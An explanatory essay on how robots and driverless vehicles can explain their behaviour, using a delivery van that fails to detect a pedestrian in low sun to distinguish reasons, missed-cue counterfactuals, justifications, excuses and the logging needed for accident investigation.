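# Explaining robot behaviour: counterfactuals about missed cues and stated reasons for action

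## How a robot's senses, decisions and explanations fit together

Robot explanation is the field of research and engineering concerned with telling people why an autonomous machine, such as a factory arm, a care robot or a driverless car, behaved as it did. The explanation may come from the machine, its maker or an investigator who reads its logs after an accident. It can give the reason the machine acted on, for example that a factory arm stopped because it detected a hand inside the fence. It can also describe what the machine would have done if it had detected something it missed, for example that an arm that kept moving would have stopped if it had detected the hand.

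People who ask "why?" usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, not the whole history of the event. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) sort such questions by the three rungs of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation": seeing (what goes with what), doing (what follows if the robot acts) and imagining (what would have happened had something been different). Questions about missed cues belong on the imagining rung, which only three of the nine approaches they compare reach.

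### From the world to the wheels

A vehicle goes through several steps to slow down for a person in the road. Light from the scene reaches a sensor, which turns it into a reading, such as pixel values from a camera or distances from a lidar, a laser rangefinder that sweeps the surroundings. Perception software turns the readings into a *percept*, an estimate of what is there, often a list of objects with a class, position and speed for each. A *decision rule* turns the percept into an action. Engineers may write this rule by hand or produce it through training, in which case it is also called a policy. The brakes, motors and steering then carry out the action.

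Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, put the part of the chain that ends in the percept into one line:

y = h(z(x, e)) + ν

Here x is the robot's own state, such as its position and speed, and e is everything in the surroundings that the robot does not measure directly, including the light, the weather and moving objects. The function z gives the sensor readings, h is the software that processes them, ν is noise, and y is the percept. The robot's decision rule is π, and its action is π(y). The sunlight and the person in the road belong to e, so they can change the action only by changing y.

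Learned software now does most of the sensing and decision-making in driverless taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that merges camera, lidar and radar readings into objects, their attributes and *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is set during training. A slower vision-language model looks for rare scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes are clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, which a separate onboard layer checks.

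Waymo keeps explicit objects in the design partly so that it can validate the system. As Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains, engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the object-finding module missed anything. Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, put more weight on the simplicity of a single large network. After an accident, an investigator with an object list can check whether the person was on it, while an investigator without one has to infer what the system perceived from the network's internal numbers. Even Waymo's object list doesn't contain everything the decoder receives, because the decoder also receives the embeddings.

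### Where the chain can fail

*Sensory failure* covers every fault between the world and the percept. Some faults begin in the sensor. In June 2025 the Japanese lunar lander Resilience landed hard after its laser rangefinder began to give wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres, an accident that Han and colleagues use to motivate their work. Sensors also drift out of calibration, or lose their view to dirt, fog or glare. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permanent faults from transient ones, such as a single flipped bit, and intermittent ones, such as a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. Low sun is hard to classify this way, because it can blind a camera that is working as built.

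Other failures begin in the software. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) defines four of them by comparing the objects in the world with those in the percept. A *missed detection* is an object in the world that is absent from the percept, and a *false alarm* is an object in the percept that is absent from the world. In a *misclassification*, the object appears in both but under different classes. In a parameter error, the class is right but the position or speed is wrong. These categories overlap. If the software places a pedestrian three metres to the left of where she stands, it misses a person in the lane and reports one on the pavement who isn't there. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) allows a large position error to count as both a missed detection and a false alarm.

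Most systems pass detections to a tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one moment to the next, so a single miss does little harm. A run of misses can make the tracker drop an object, which is called a *lost track*. In the scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a car stopped ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. *Stale data* is a percept that was right a moment ago but is now out of date. Nascimento and colleagues simulated it by delaying the perception output by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds; a vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers nearly six metres in the longer delay.

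The same group tried to measure how much such faults matter. They ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, and in 9,661 of them they set up one of six distortions of the control software's input. Missed detections, blind regions, angular errors, delays and phantom vehicles all raised the odds of a collision significantly. Errors in the perceived distance of other vehicles narrowed the gaps between vehicles but did not raise the odds significantly. The study simulated only one junction and generated its perception data from the simulator's ground truth, so the relative effects of these faults may not carry over to a city street. Still, the result for phantom vehicles is evidence against treating false alarms as a harmless side effect of caution.

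A fault can also occur after sensing. The robot may perceive the scene correctly but follow a bad decision rule, or it may command full braking and the brakes fail. In both cases, "it did not see her" would be a false explanation.

### The delivery van

A driverless delivery van travels along a street at 10 m/s. It brakes when its detector reports a person in its path with a confidence of at least 0.6. A person is in the path, and a low sun is shining into the camera. The detector's confidence stays at 0.35 from 25 m away until the van is 8 m from the person, when it rises above 0.6. The van brakes but still hits the person.

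The person is a *cue*, a feature of the surroundings that should affect what the robot does. For 17 metres, or 1.7 seconds, the person is also a *missed cue*: present in the world but absent from the percept. (A cue that enters the percept in the wrong form, such as a person listed as a post, counts as missed as well.)

A threshold that rejects a score of 0.35 is useful because detectors produce many weak candidates, and a van that braked for all of them would keep stopping for shadows. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) required an average confidence of 0.75 across five detectors to limit false alarms. They set any single detector's score below 0.20 to zero. They do not offer these figures as a universal standard, and say a warehouse robot might manage with a lower threshold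 than a fast car needs.

Their simulations resemble the van's situation. In one run, a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour in clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign. At 25.55 m, the distance they had calculated for a comfortable stop, the average confidence was almost zero. It rose above 0.75 only when the car was within 13.55 m. The parallel is limited because the object is a sign rather than a person, and the obstacle is an ambulance rather than the sun. Many of the "low sun" runs put the sun below the horizon, and a run with severe glare also used an altered sign, so it does not isolate the effect of glare.

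NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 into crashes of Tesla cars using the company's camera-based driving system in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The agency was still gathering evidence in July 2026, when it asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), for the greatest distance at which its sensors detect an object in glare and, separately, the greatest distance at which they classify one.

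### Reasons, causes and foils

The question "Why did it not stop earlier?" contains a comparison. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, write such questions as "Why A and not B?", where A is the fact, or what happened, and B is the *foil*, the alternative the questioner has in mind. A and B must concern the same variable, and they cannot both be true. In the van's case, the fact is that it held its speed at 25 m and the foil is that it braked there. Someone who asks why the van did not swerve has a different foil and needs a different answer.

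Love and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that runs a memory exercise. The user gets a sequence of symbols wrong, and the robot ends the task instead of repeating the sequence. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. The first part gives an *explicit reason*, a consideration that the system represented and used in its decision. "Reason" here means what led the robot to act, whether or not it justified the action. The second part is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if a specified thing had been different.

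Suppose that a shadow across the user's face had raised the estimate to 0.8. The robot's reason would still be the frustration level. The shadow would be an *implicit cause*, a factor that shaped the behaviour without being represented in the decision. The low sun and the missed person are both implicit causes of the van's accident.

A counterfactual about the van can depend only on its internal workings, as in "had the confidence been 0.6 at 25 m, the van would have braked". Anyone with the log and the decision rule can work that out. A *missed-cue counterfactual* has the form "had the robot perceived X, it would have done Y", and it also requires that X was there to perceive. Evaluating it takes an *intervention*, which means setting a single variable of a causal model to a chosen value, cutting the links that normally determine it, and recomputing whatever depends on it. For the van, this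 means entering a person into the percept at 25 m, regardless of the sun's effect on the camera, and running the decision rule again.

### Three answers to one question

Three people might answer the question about the van in three ways.

| Answer to "why did it not stop earlier?" | What it tells a listener | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "It took the road to be clear." | What the van acted on | That the road was not clear, and what hid the person |
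| "Had it detected the person at 25 m it would have stopped." | Which missing input separates the collision from the foil | Why the detector failed, and whether a better one would have coped with the light |
| "The threshold was 0.6." | Which setting turned a score of 0.35 into no reaction | The person, the sun, and the false alarms that a lower setting would bring |

All three can be *faithful*, meaning that they report what actually produced the behaviour rather than just sounding plausible, but each needs some care.

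Saying that the van "took the road to be clear" is an interpretation of what its software recorded. The software may contain no entry for "road clear", only a list of detections with no person on it. That can mean that the sensors covered the road and found nobody, or that part of the road was out of their view, but a listener who hears "clear" will assume the first.

The answer about 25 m claims that the van would have braked and that it would have stopped in time. The first claim follows from the van's decision rule, but the second depends on its stopping distance, which the rule does not contain. "Detected" is also imprecise, since a score of 0.35 could count as a detection. The exact condition is a report with a confidence of at least 0.6.

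The threshold was also 0.6 on every day when the van stopped properly, so by itself it does not distinguish this journey from the others. It is useful to an engineer because the company can change it, and it supports another counterfactual, that the van would have begun to brake at 25 m if the threshold had been 0.3.

None of this makes the person one of the van's reasons. A list of reasons can contain only the parts of the percept that the decision rule used, and between 25 m and 8 m the percept contained no person. The detector's score of 0.35 was not a reason either, because it fell below the threshold of 0.6, and a weakly detected person then gives the same result as an empty street. If the engineers save the detector's scores before applying the threshold, the 0.35 will remain in the log as evidence of what happened, even though the van did not act on it.

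When a van brakes for a false alarm, its reasons include the entry "person ahead", which investigators can find and show to be false. A misclassified person also leaves an entry, but with the wrong label, and stale data leave an outdated entry. If the detector misses a person altogether, there is no entry to correct. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* therefore requires a redundant sensor source to verify a missed detection. After an accident, a witness or a street camera can serve the same purpose.

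## Deciding whether a reason, a cause or an excuse is called for

"It did not stop because it did not see her" is a true explanation of the delivery van's accident, but it neither gives the van's reason for driving on nor shows that driving on was right. Philosophers of action have drawn distinctions that help separate these claims.

### Reasons that favour, motivate and explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way revised in 2024, separates three kinds of reason. A *normative reason* counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is a consideration in the light of which someone acts. An *explanatory reason* helps to explain the action, whether or not it favoured the action or moved the agent. The same fact can be more than one kind of reason. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that favours the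 tax and may also move the finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit, which moves her but does not favour the tax.

The entry's main example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. No normative reason favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the act. These differ because Othello, when deciding what to do, thinks about what Desdemona has done and not about his own beliefs.

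A van that brakes for a shadow is in a similar position. The supposed person is its motivating reason, the entry in its percept is the explanatory reason, and there is no normative reason to brake. In the accident, the woman in the road was a normative reason to brake from the moment she was there, but she became a motivating reason only when the van detected her. "It did not see her" is only an explanatory reason.

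Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be anyone's reason. On one view, only facts can be reasons, so Othello had only an apparent reason for killing Desdemona. On another, his reason was the false proposition he believed, that she was unfaithful. Peter Unger objected to the second view because it sounds contradictory to say that someone's reason was that the shop was about to close, and then add that it wasn't. Someone explaining a robot can avoid the dispute by writing "it braked because its percept contained a person" instead of "it braked because a person was ahead", since both sides can accept the first sentence.

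### When the belief is missing

A van that keeps only a list of detected objects drives on by default, so it has no false belief like Othello's to explain why it didn't stop. An investigator who looks for its reason for not stopping will find only its reason for driving, which is the delivery. Another design also keeps a map of the road surface, marks each patch as free, occupied or unknown, and drives only over patches marked free. If the low sun leads such a van to mark the woman's patch as free, it acts on a false consideration that an investigator can find in the log.

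An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that explanations by belief support counterfactuals, such as that Othello would not have killed Desdemona if he had not believed she was unfaithful. While that counterfactual removes a belief, a missed-cue counterfactual adds a percept that the robot lacked, so whoever states it has to specify what the robot would have perceived, where, and how early.

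Missing information also makes it unclear what an agent ought to have done. In a case from Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks like one. *Objectivists* hold that he has no reason to drink it, because reasons depend on the facts alone. *Perspectivists* hold that his reasonable belief that it is gin and tonic gives him a reason. Objectivists would therefore say the van ought to have braked at 25 m, whereas perspectivists would say it was permitted to drive on.

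The revised entry describes a way to keep both verdicts. When people deliberate or give advice, they try to discover what someone ought to do given all the facts, while what that person ought to do given what they knew bears on whether they were rational or culpable. A company that says its van "behaved correctly" should therefore add "given what it had detected". Even then the claim can be challenged, because perspectivists disagree about whether a fact has to be known to count or only within reach. The detector's score of 0.35 is a borderline case because the van's software had produced it but the van's rule did not use it.

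### How people explain behaviour

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle in *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005), ordinary people explain what others do by first sorting the behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They call an action intentional if the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to perform the action, had the skill to do so, and was aware of carrying out the intention. They explain such actions through the agent's reasons and decisions, but explain unintentional behaviour mechanically, much as they would explain a tree falling.

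Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, list the four modes of explanation in Malle's theory:

- A **reason** is what the agent acted on. The van braked because there was a person in its path.
- A **causal history of reasons** is the background from which the reasons came. The van brakes readily for cyclists because its training data contained many of them.
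- An **enabling factor** accounts for how an intended action succeeded. The van managed to stop in time because its tyres were new.
- A **mere cause** produces behaviour without any reason or intention. The van hit the woman because the sun had blinded its camera.

The second mode is easy to confuse with the first. Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference with Jessie, who punishes her son for breaking a window. Her reason is that he broke it. Her being a tyrant may also explain the punishment, but she would never have reasoned "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son". Similarly, a van's training data can explain why the van responds to cyclists as it does, but the van does not consult that data on the road.

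In *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017), Maartje de Graaf and Malle proposed that robots should explain themselves as people do, giving reasons, in the language of beliefs and desires, for intentional actions and causes for unintentional behaviour. They argue, as Tim Miller reports in his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in the framework they use for one another. Thellman and de Graaf add that a robot must first be able to tell its intentional actions from its unintentional behaviour.

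Two studies support the claim about what people expect. De Graaf and Malle (2019) found that people use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) found in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* that people also readily explain what driverless cars do by the cars' purposes. But these findings support that claim more strongly than they support the recommendation, because people might be wrong to expect a robot to have beliefs.

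The proposal is also harder to apply to a missed cue than to a dropped cup, because the same 1.7 seconds of driving can be described as something like an intentional action ("it drove along the street") or as something unintentional ("it failed to stop for a woman"). Donald Davidson made the general point in 1963, when he defined the reason for an action relative to a description of it.

Choosing the wrong description can do harm. Suppose the woman's brother asks why the van kept going, assuming that it had seen her. "It was making a delivery" is a true reason for driving along the street, but he will take it to mean that the van chose the delivery over his sister's safety. The explainer has to correct his assumption by telling him that the van made no decision about her, and then give the cause.

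### Justification and excuse

People who ask about an accident often want to know whether anyone did wrong. The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses*, distinguished two ways to answer an accusation. A *justification* denies that the action was wrong. An *excuse* grants that it was wrong, or at least bad, but denies that the agent was fully responsible. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies the distinction to a host who serves his guests a poisoned cake. If he did not know about the poison, through no fault of his own, he has an excuse. If the guests were about to murder his family, he might have a justification.

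Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both clear someone of blame, and that philosophers have struggled to agree on how they differ. A perspectivist, for example, might say that the ignorant host was justified in serving the cake, rather than excused. For the van, Austin's version of the distinction is more useful because it separates the question of what should have happened in the road from the question of who is responsible.

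"Had the van detected her at 25 m, it would have stopped" describes how the decision rule responds to a detected person, not whether the failure to detect her was acceptable. It is therefore not an excuse on its own. If a technician had left a cover over the camera that morning, the van would have missed the woman just as it did in the low sun, and the counterfactual would be just as true, yet nobody would think the company had excused itself by stating it. The counterfactual cannot be a justification either, because it implies that stopping was the right response, and the van did not stop.

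It lacks an account of the failure. Malle writes that people hold an agent responsible for an unintended outcome when the agent could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. For the van, the first condition raises practical questions. Could the van have slowed down when the sun was in its camera? Would a lidar have detected her? Had the engineers seen scores as low as 0.35 for real people in earlier tests? Since a van has no duties of its own, the second condition makes these questions for the people who designed, tested and released it. Legal blame follows further rules. An excuse needs answers to these questions, but a missed-cue counterfactual can be true whatever the answers are.

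A perspectivist might reply that the van was justified, since it is right to drive on when one has no sign of anyone ahead. That may be a good defence, but it rests on what the percept contained and on a norm about driving with that percept, not on the counterfactual.

### Four versions of the accident

A true missed-cue counterfactual helps to locate the fault. Suppose the van needs 12 m to stop from 10 m/s, made up of 2 m before the brakes take hold and 10 m of steady braking. Suppose also that a good decision rule brakes as soon as the percept contains a person in the van's path, and a bad one waits until the person is within 10 m. The percept may be right and include the woman when she is 25 m away, or wrong and omit her until she is 8 m away.

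| | Decision rule right | Decision rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Percept right** | The van brakes at 25 m and stops 13 m short of her. Give the reason: "It detected a person in its path." | The van brakes at 10 m and hits her at about 4.5 m/s. Give the rule: "It had detected her at 25 m, but it was set to wait until 10 m." |
| **Percept wrong** | The van brakes at 8 m and hits her at about 6.3 m/s. Give the missed-cue counterfactual and the cause of the miss: "Had it detected her at 25 m, it would have stopped. Low sun hid her from the camera." | The van brakes at 8 m and hits her at about 6.3 m/s. Give both faults: "Low sun hid her until 8 m, and even if it had detected her at 25 m, it would have braked too late." |

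If the percept and the rule are both right, the van's reason for stopping is also a normative reason to stop, so one sentence stating it both explains and justifies the stop. A passenger who never saw the woman and is annoyed about the sudden stop needs nothing more.

If the van detected her and the rule was bad, ignorance is no excuse. The company might still try to justify the rule, perhaps by arguing that earlier braking would cause more rear-end collisions, but defending a policy would need evidence about many journeys.

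The two cases with a wrong percept look identical to a bystander, because the van brakes at the same place and hits the woman at the same speed. Only the counterfactual distinguishes them. Earlier detection would have prevented the collision with the good rule, but with the bad rule it would only have lowered the impact speed from 6.3 to 4.5 m/s. An investigator who stops at the blinded camera will miss the bad rule, and a company that repairs only the camera will leave that rule in use.

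The table clearly separates percept from rule, but the threshold of 0.6 could belong to either. If a score of 0.35 does not count as a detection, the percept was wrong; otherwise, the fault may lie in the rule. The facts are the same either way, but "the sensor missed her" suggests the camera supplier is responsible, while "the rule ignored a weak detection" suggests it is whoever set the threshold. An explanation that gives both the score and the threshold lets the listener judge where the fault lies.

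The table does not cover failures that come after the decision, such as failed brakes. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, distinguish a robot that drops an object because its gripper failed from one that drops it because it falsely believes someone told it to. The fitting counterfactual for the first robot is that it would have held on if its gripper had not failed.

Two errors can also cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who glances at a stopped clock showing five and leaves for an appointment. It happens to be five, but the person is lucky, not guided by that fact. Suppose the sun hides the woman from the van, but a shadow beside her registers as a person and the van stops. "It stopped because there was a person ahead" is a bad explanation, even though the log recorded a person and one was there, because the van was responding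 to the shadow. It would have stopped even if the woman had been absent, and it would have hit her if there had been no shadow. People rarely investigate good outcomes, so such a fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

### What explanations do to trust

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in all, on how people respond when a robot justifies itself. The experiments concern situations where norms conflict, so that a robot has to violate one to uphold another and some people will disapprove whatever it does. A mere explanation tells people why the robot acted, while a justification also names the norms and values that the action upheld. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did,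 even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still believe it is generally able to make trustworthy decisions.

This is good evidence about robots that choose between norms, but it offers little guidance for the van, because the van did not weigh the woman's safety against anything. Saying after the accident that the van "upholds the value of safety" would sound like a justification, but there would be no action for it to justify.

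*Trust violations due to error or choice* (Kox et al., 2025) tests a case closer to a missed cue. Participants worked with a human or robotic partner and ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Citing the failed detection repaired every measured dimension of trustworthiness, while citing the choice of route repaired only the partner's perceived ability, not its perceived benevolence or integrity. The results did not differ between human and robotic partners.

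The two studies can be reconciled, even though a partner who cites the mission is offering something like a justification. Phillips and Malle compared ways of explaining a choice, while Kox and colleagues compared an error with a choice. A justification can improve on a bare explanation of a choice and still do less for trust than learning that the partner made no choice. The content of the justification also matters, and a fast route is a weak reason to risk a partner's safety.

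The second result also gives companies a motive to describe choices as errors. A company can truthfully say that the van failed to detect her, but somebody also chose the threshold that her score did not reach. A company that mentions only the failure gives the account that people forgive more readily. Researchers cannot tell from measurements of trust whether an explanation is faithful, because a false report of an error might repair trust as well as a true one.

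Besides explaining itself, a robot can repair trust by offering compensation. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let its human partner down. Compensation worked better than the other repair messages. It raised trust and willingness to collaborate, and it reduced discomfort.

### Norms the robot really uses

Arnold and colleagues argue that a robot that shares space with people should give explanations that accurately describe what caused its action, what purpose the action served, and which norms the system took into account. They consider it unacceptable for a manufacturer to write a good justification and have the robot recite it, even if that justification would help with people who disagree with the action. They also object to the common practice of fitting a readable approximation to an opaque network after the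 fact, because the approximation can miss what drove the behaviour.

Their reason is that people use explanations to decide what to do next, so an explanation amounts to a set of claims about how the robot will behave in other conditions. They discuss a patrol robot near Los Angeles. When a fight broke out nearby, a bystander tried to call the police by pressing the robot's buttons. No call went out, and the robot continued its round, advising people not to litter. It could have told her what its job was, which rules it followed, and that only an authorised city official could redirect it. Each of these statements, if true of the system, would have helped her decide to find a phone.

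Suppose the delivery van announces, "I put pedestrians before punctuality." The claim is faithful only if something in the system weighs the two and gives pedestrians priority. An engineer could test this by making the delivery very late in simulation and checking whether the van still brakes as early for a person. If the system doesn't represent punctuality, the van may well brake for everyone, but the claim is unfaithful because the system never weighs the two.

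A justification doesn't have to mention the robot's workings. If there was a woman in the road, stopping was right, and a bystander can say so without knowing anything about the software. That claim is easy to confuse with the claim that the van stopped because a norm required it, which does depend on how the van works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with a man who saves a child from a fire because he expects a reward. He does the right thing, but he doesn't respond to the child's need as a moral reason, and he deserves less credit. Arnold and colleagues' requirement applies to claims about why the van stopped, which are also more useful for predicting what the van or the man will do next time.

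This requirement is hard to meet because many learned driving systems contain no list of norms that an explanation could cite. Arnold and colleagues argue that standards of explanation should not be relaxed for opaque systems, and they outline an architecture that represents its norms explicitly. If a system has no explicit norms, the honest course is to attribute the norm to the people who applied it. Engineers weighed missed people against needless stops when they set the van's threshold, so any justification has to come from them.

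Listeners may be willing to look beyond the robot for an explanation. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero and colleagues asked people about robots that deceived someone. Participants offered the fewest justifications, and were most likely to mention someone other than the robot, when the robot concealed one of its own capabilities.

### Whether a robot has reasons at all

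A sceptic will say that a van has no reasons, and that talk of what it "took" to be there is a figure of speech. A strong version of this argument comes from work on human action, where many philosophers hold that an agent acts for a reason only if it sees something to be said for the action. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on every radio he comes across and sees no point in doing so. The man doesn't seem to act for a reason, and a van that brakes whenever a number passes 0.6 seems similar.

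Daniel Dennett gave the best-known reply. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics, and someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the system will work as its makers intended. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this last strategy predicts its behaviour reliably. The van stops for people and drives around parked cars, so it would have at least simple beliefs and desires.

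Critics answer that useful predictions are not enough to justify ascribing mental states. John Searle distinguishes real mental states from the "as if" kind, which we ascribe to a lawn when we call it thirsty. Ned Block described a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. It would converse as well as a person, so we could predict it well by taking the intentional stance, but few people would credit it with thoughts.

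Missed cues show another limit of the intentional stance. When we take this stance, we assign a system the beliefs it *ought* to have. A van facing a woman 25 m away ought to believe that she is there, so we predict that it will brake. That prediction is wrong in the case someone needs explained, when the van misses her. Dennett expected such failures and recommended going back to the lower stances when a system breaks down. The design stance explains a failure caused by a threshold that rejects weak scores in glare, and the physical stance explains one caused by a cracked lens.

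Research on attributing intentions from outside runs into a similar problem. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that observes how a driverless car behaves in many situations and estimates the probability of each action *a* and next state *s′* from a state *s*:

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The car's "intention" to satisfy a desire, such as letting a pedestrian cross, is the total probability of all paths from its present state that end with the desired action in a suitable state. The method can then explain, for example, that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. Montese points out that this probability mixes how strongly the car's choices favour an outcome with how easy the surroundings make that outcome.

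It could also confuse failing to detect pedestrians with ignoring them. If the states record people who were actually in the road, P(brake | person ahead, low sun) will be low both for a van that often misses people in low sun and for a van that detects them and drives on. Both would appear to have a weak intention to let pedestrians cross. One has to check what each van detected to tell them apart.

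An engineer can test whether "person ahead" was an explicit reason for the van's braking by deleting the entry and checking whether the van still brakes. Searle and Dennett disagree about what a mind is, but both could accept the result, so an explainer doesn't have to settle that question before describing the van.

The choice of words still affects what listeners infer. In an online experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video in which a man moved a ball from under one cup to another while a humanoid robot called Pepper was looking away. The robot missed the ball's new position and acted without that cue. 19% of participants attributed its behaviour to a belief that the man was deceiving it, although the researchers argue that such robots have no working ability to represent other people's beliefs. "Its percept contained no person until 8 m" is clumsier than "it thought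 the road was clear", but it is less likely to make a listener imagine a driver who looked, considered and went on.

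## Finding out what the robot perceived

An investigator who writes "its percept contained no person until 8 m" needs a record of what the van's software represented as present and an independent record of what was there. The investigator first identifies when the van made its decision, then recovers the percept from that moment and compares it with the independent record. The last step is to trace back from the van's action towards its sensors to find where the process failed.

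### The moment and the percept

The decision that matters often comes before the robot visibly reacts. The delivery van braked 8 m from the woman, but it needs 12 m to stop, so to avoid her it had to start braking between 25 m and 12 m away. At 10 m/s, the van covered that stretch in 1.3 seconds. An investigator who starts from the moment of braking will find the entry "person ahead" followed by a correct response, and may conclude that the software worked.

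The percept must be the one the decision rule received at the time. Replay software may use later readings to smooth an object's path or fill gaps in it, and so may insert a person the van had not yet detected. Unsynchronised clocks can also cause errors. If the camera's and brake controller's clocks differ by 0.3 seconds, the position of a van travelling at 10 m/s is uncertain by 3 m, which is enough to confuse a detection that came in time with one that came too late.

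### Working back to the fault

Suppose a street camera shows that the woman was in the road throughout. The investigator can now check each link, starting from the action.

| Link | What to check | What the van must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes and steering | Did the van do what its software commanded? | Commands, measured speed and steering angle |
| Decision rule | Was the command right for the percept? | The percept as the rule received it, the software version and its settings |
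| Tracker | Did it keep the objects that the detector found? | Track history, including dropped tracks and changes of class |
| Detector | Did it produce a candidate for the woman, and with what confidence? | Every candidate and its score, including those below the threshold |
| Sensor | Do the readings contain her? | Raw images, lidar points and radar returns, with their times |

A link has failed if its input was good enough and its output was not. The van's brakes worked as commanded, and driving on was the right response when the van had perceived nobody. The tracker had no detection to keep. The detector produced a candidate with a score of 0.35, so the investigator checks the stored image. If a person can make out a figure there, the detector is probably at fault. If the sun has turned that part of the image white, the problem began at the camera.

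Many cases fall between these two, because the figure is faint but recognisable to someone who knows where to look. Re-creating the scene may then help. Marfil and colleagues review work on robots that reproduce a situation in a simulator and repeat the perceptual experience until they find what caused an anomaly. An engineer could do the same for the van by raising the simulated sun and checking whether the detector's score recovers. The reliability of the result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces glare in that camera.

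Whatever the answer, the decision rule still needs its own test, because a blinded camera can hide a bad one.

### Why a missed cue needs a second source

An object list with no person on it looks the same whether the street was empty or the detector missed someone. A driverless vehicle often has no one aboard to say which happened. SAE, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, notes in *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) that the driving system "could be the only witness of a collision event". If that system missed the person, evidence that someone was there has to come from another source.

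A second source is more useful the less likely it is to fail for the same reason as the first. Video from the van's camera adds little, because the glare that caused the detector to fail is in the video too. A lidar supplies its own light, so its readings may show a woman whom the camera missed. Street cameras, witnesses and damage to the vehicle can also establish that she was there, though damage will not show where she was two seconds before the impact.

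Other drivers' behaviour can also provide evidence. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, simulated a car whose software looks for groups of two or more nearby vehicles that make the same manoeuvre in nearly the same place within 20 seconds. If they all change lanes at one spot, away from any junction, and the detector has found nothing there, the software uses logic rules to infer that it missed an obstacle. An investigator could apply the same reasoning to a recorded drive. But drivers change lanes for many reasons, and the evidence in these simulations came through the car's own cameras. On a quiet street with one van and one pedestrian, there may also be no other traffic to observe.

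Engineers can also run the stored readings through a better detector. If it finds the woman at 25 m, the readings contained enough information to detect her, and the van's own detector missed her. If it finds nobody, the result is inconclusive, because the road may have been empty or the readings may have been too poor for any detector. A detector can report people who were never there, so a positive result is more convincing when it agrees with a street camera or a lidar. If engineers have since trained the better detector on this accident, its success shows little about how well a detector could have done before the accident.

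### What the recorder has to keep

None of this works unless the robot stores the right data before anyone knows they will matter. An ordinary car's event data recorder is not enough. The EU rules on EUR-Lex define it as a device that records the vehicle's "dynamic, time-series data" just before an event such as a crash. For the van, it would show steady speed, late braking and an impact. That record would be equally consistent with the van missing the person, the van following a bad decision rule, or the person stepping out at the last moment.

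In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry a more suitable device, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the robot's internal state. They called it "ethical" because they considered it essential for establishing accountability after an accident. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield described starting to write a software version that engineers could build into a robot. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues treat the stored data as one part of a wider investigation. This approach suits missed cues well because the box can't supply evidence from outside the robot.

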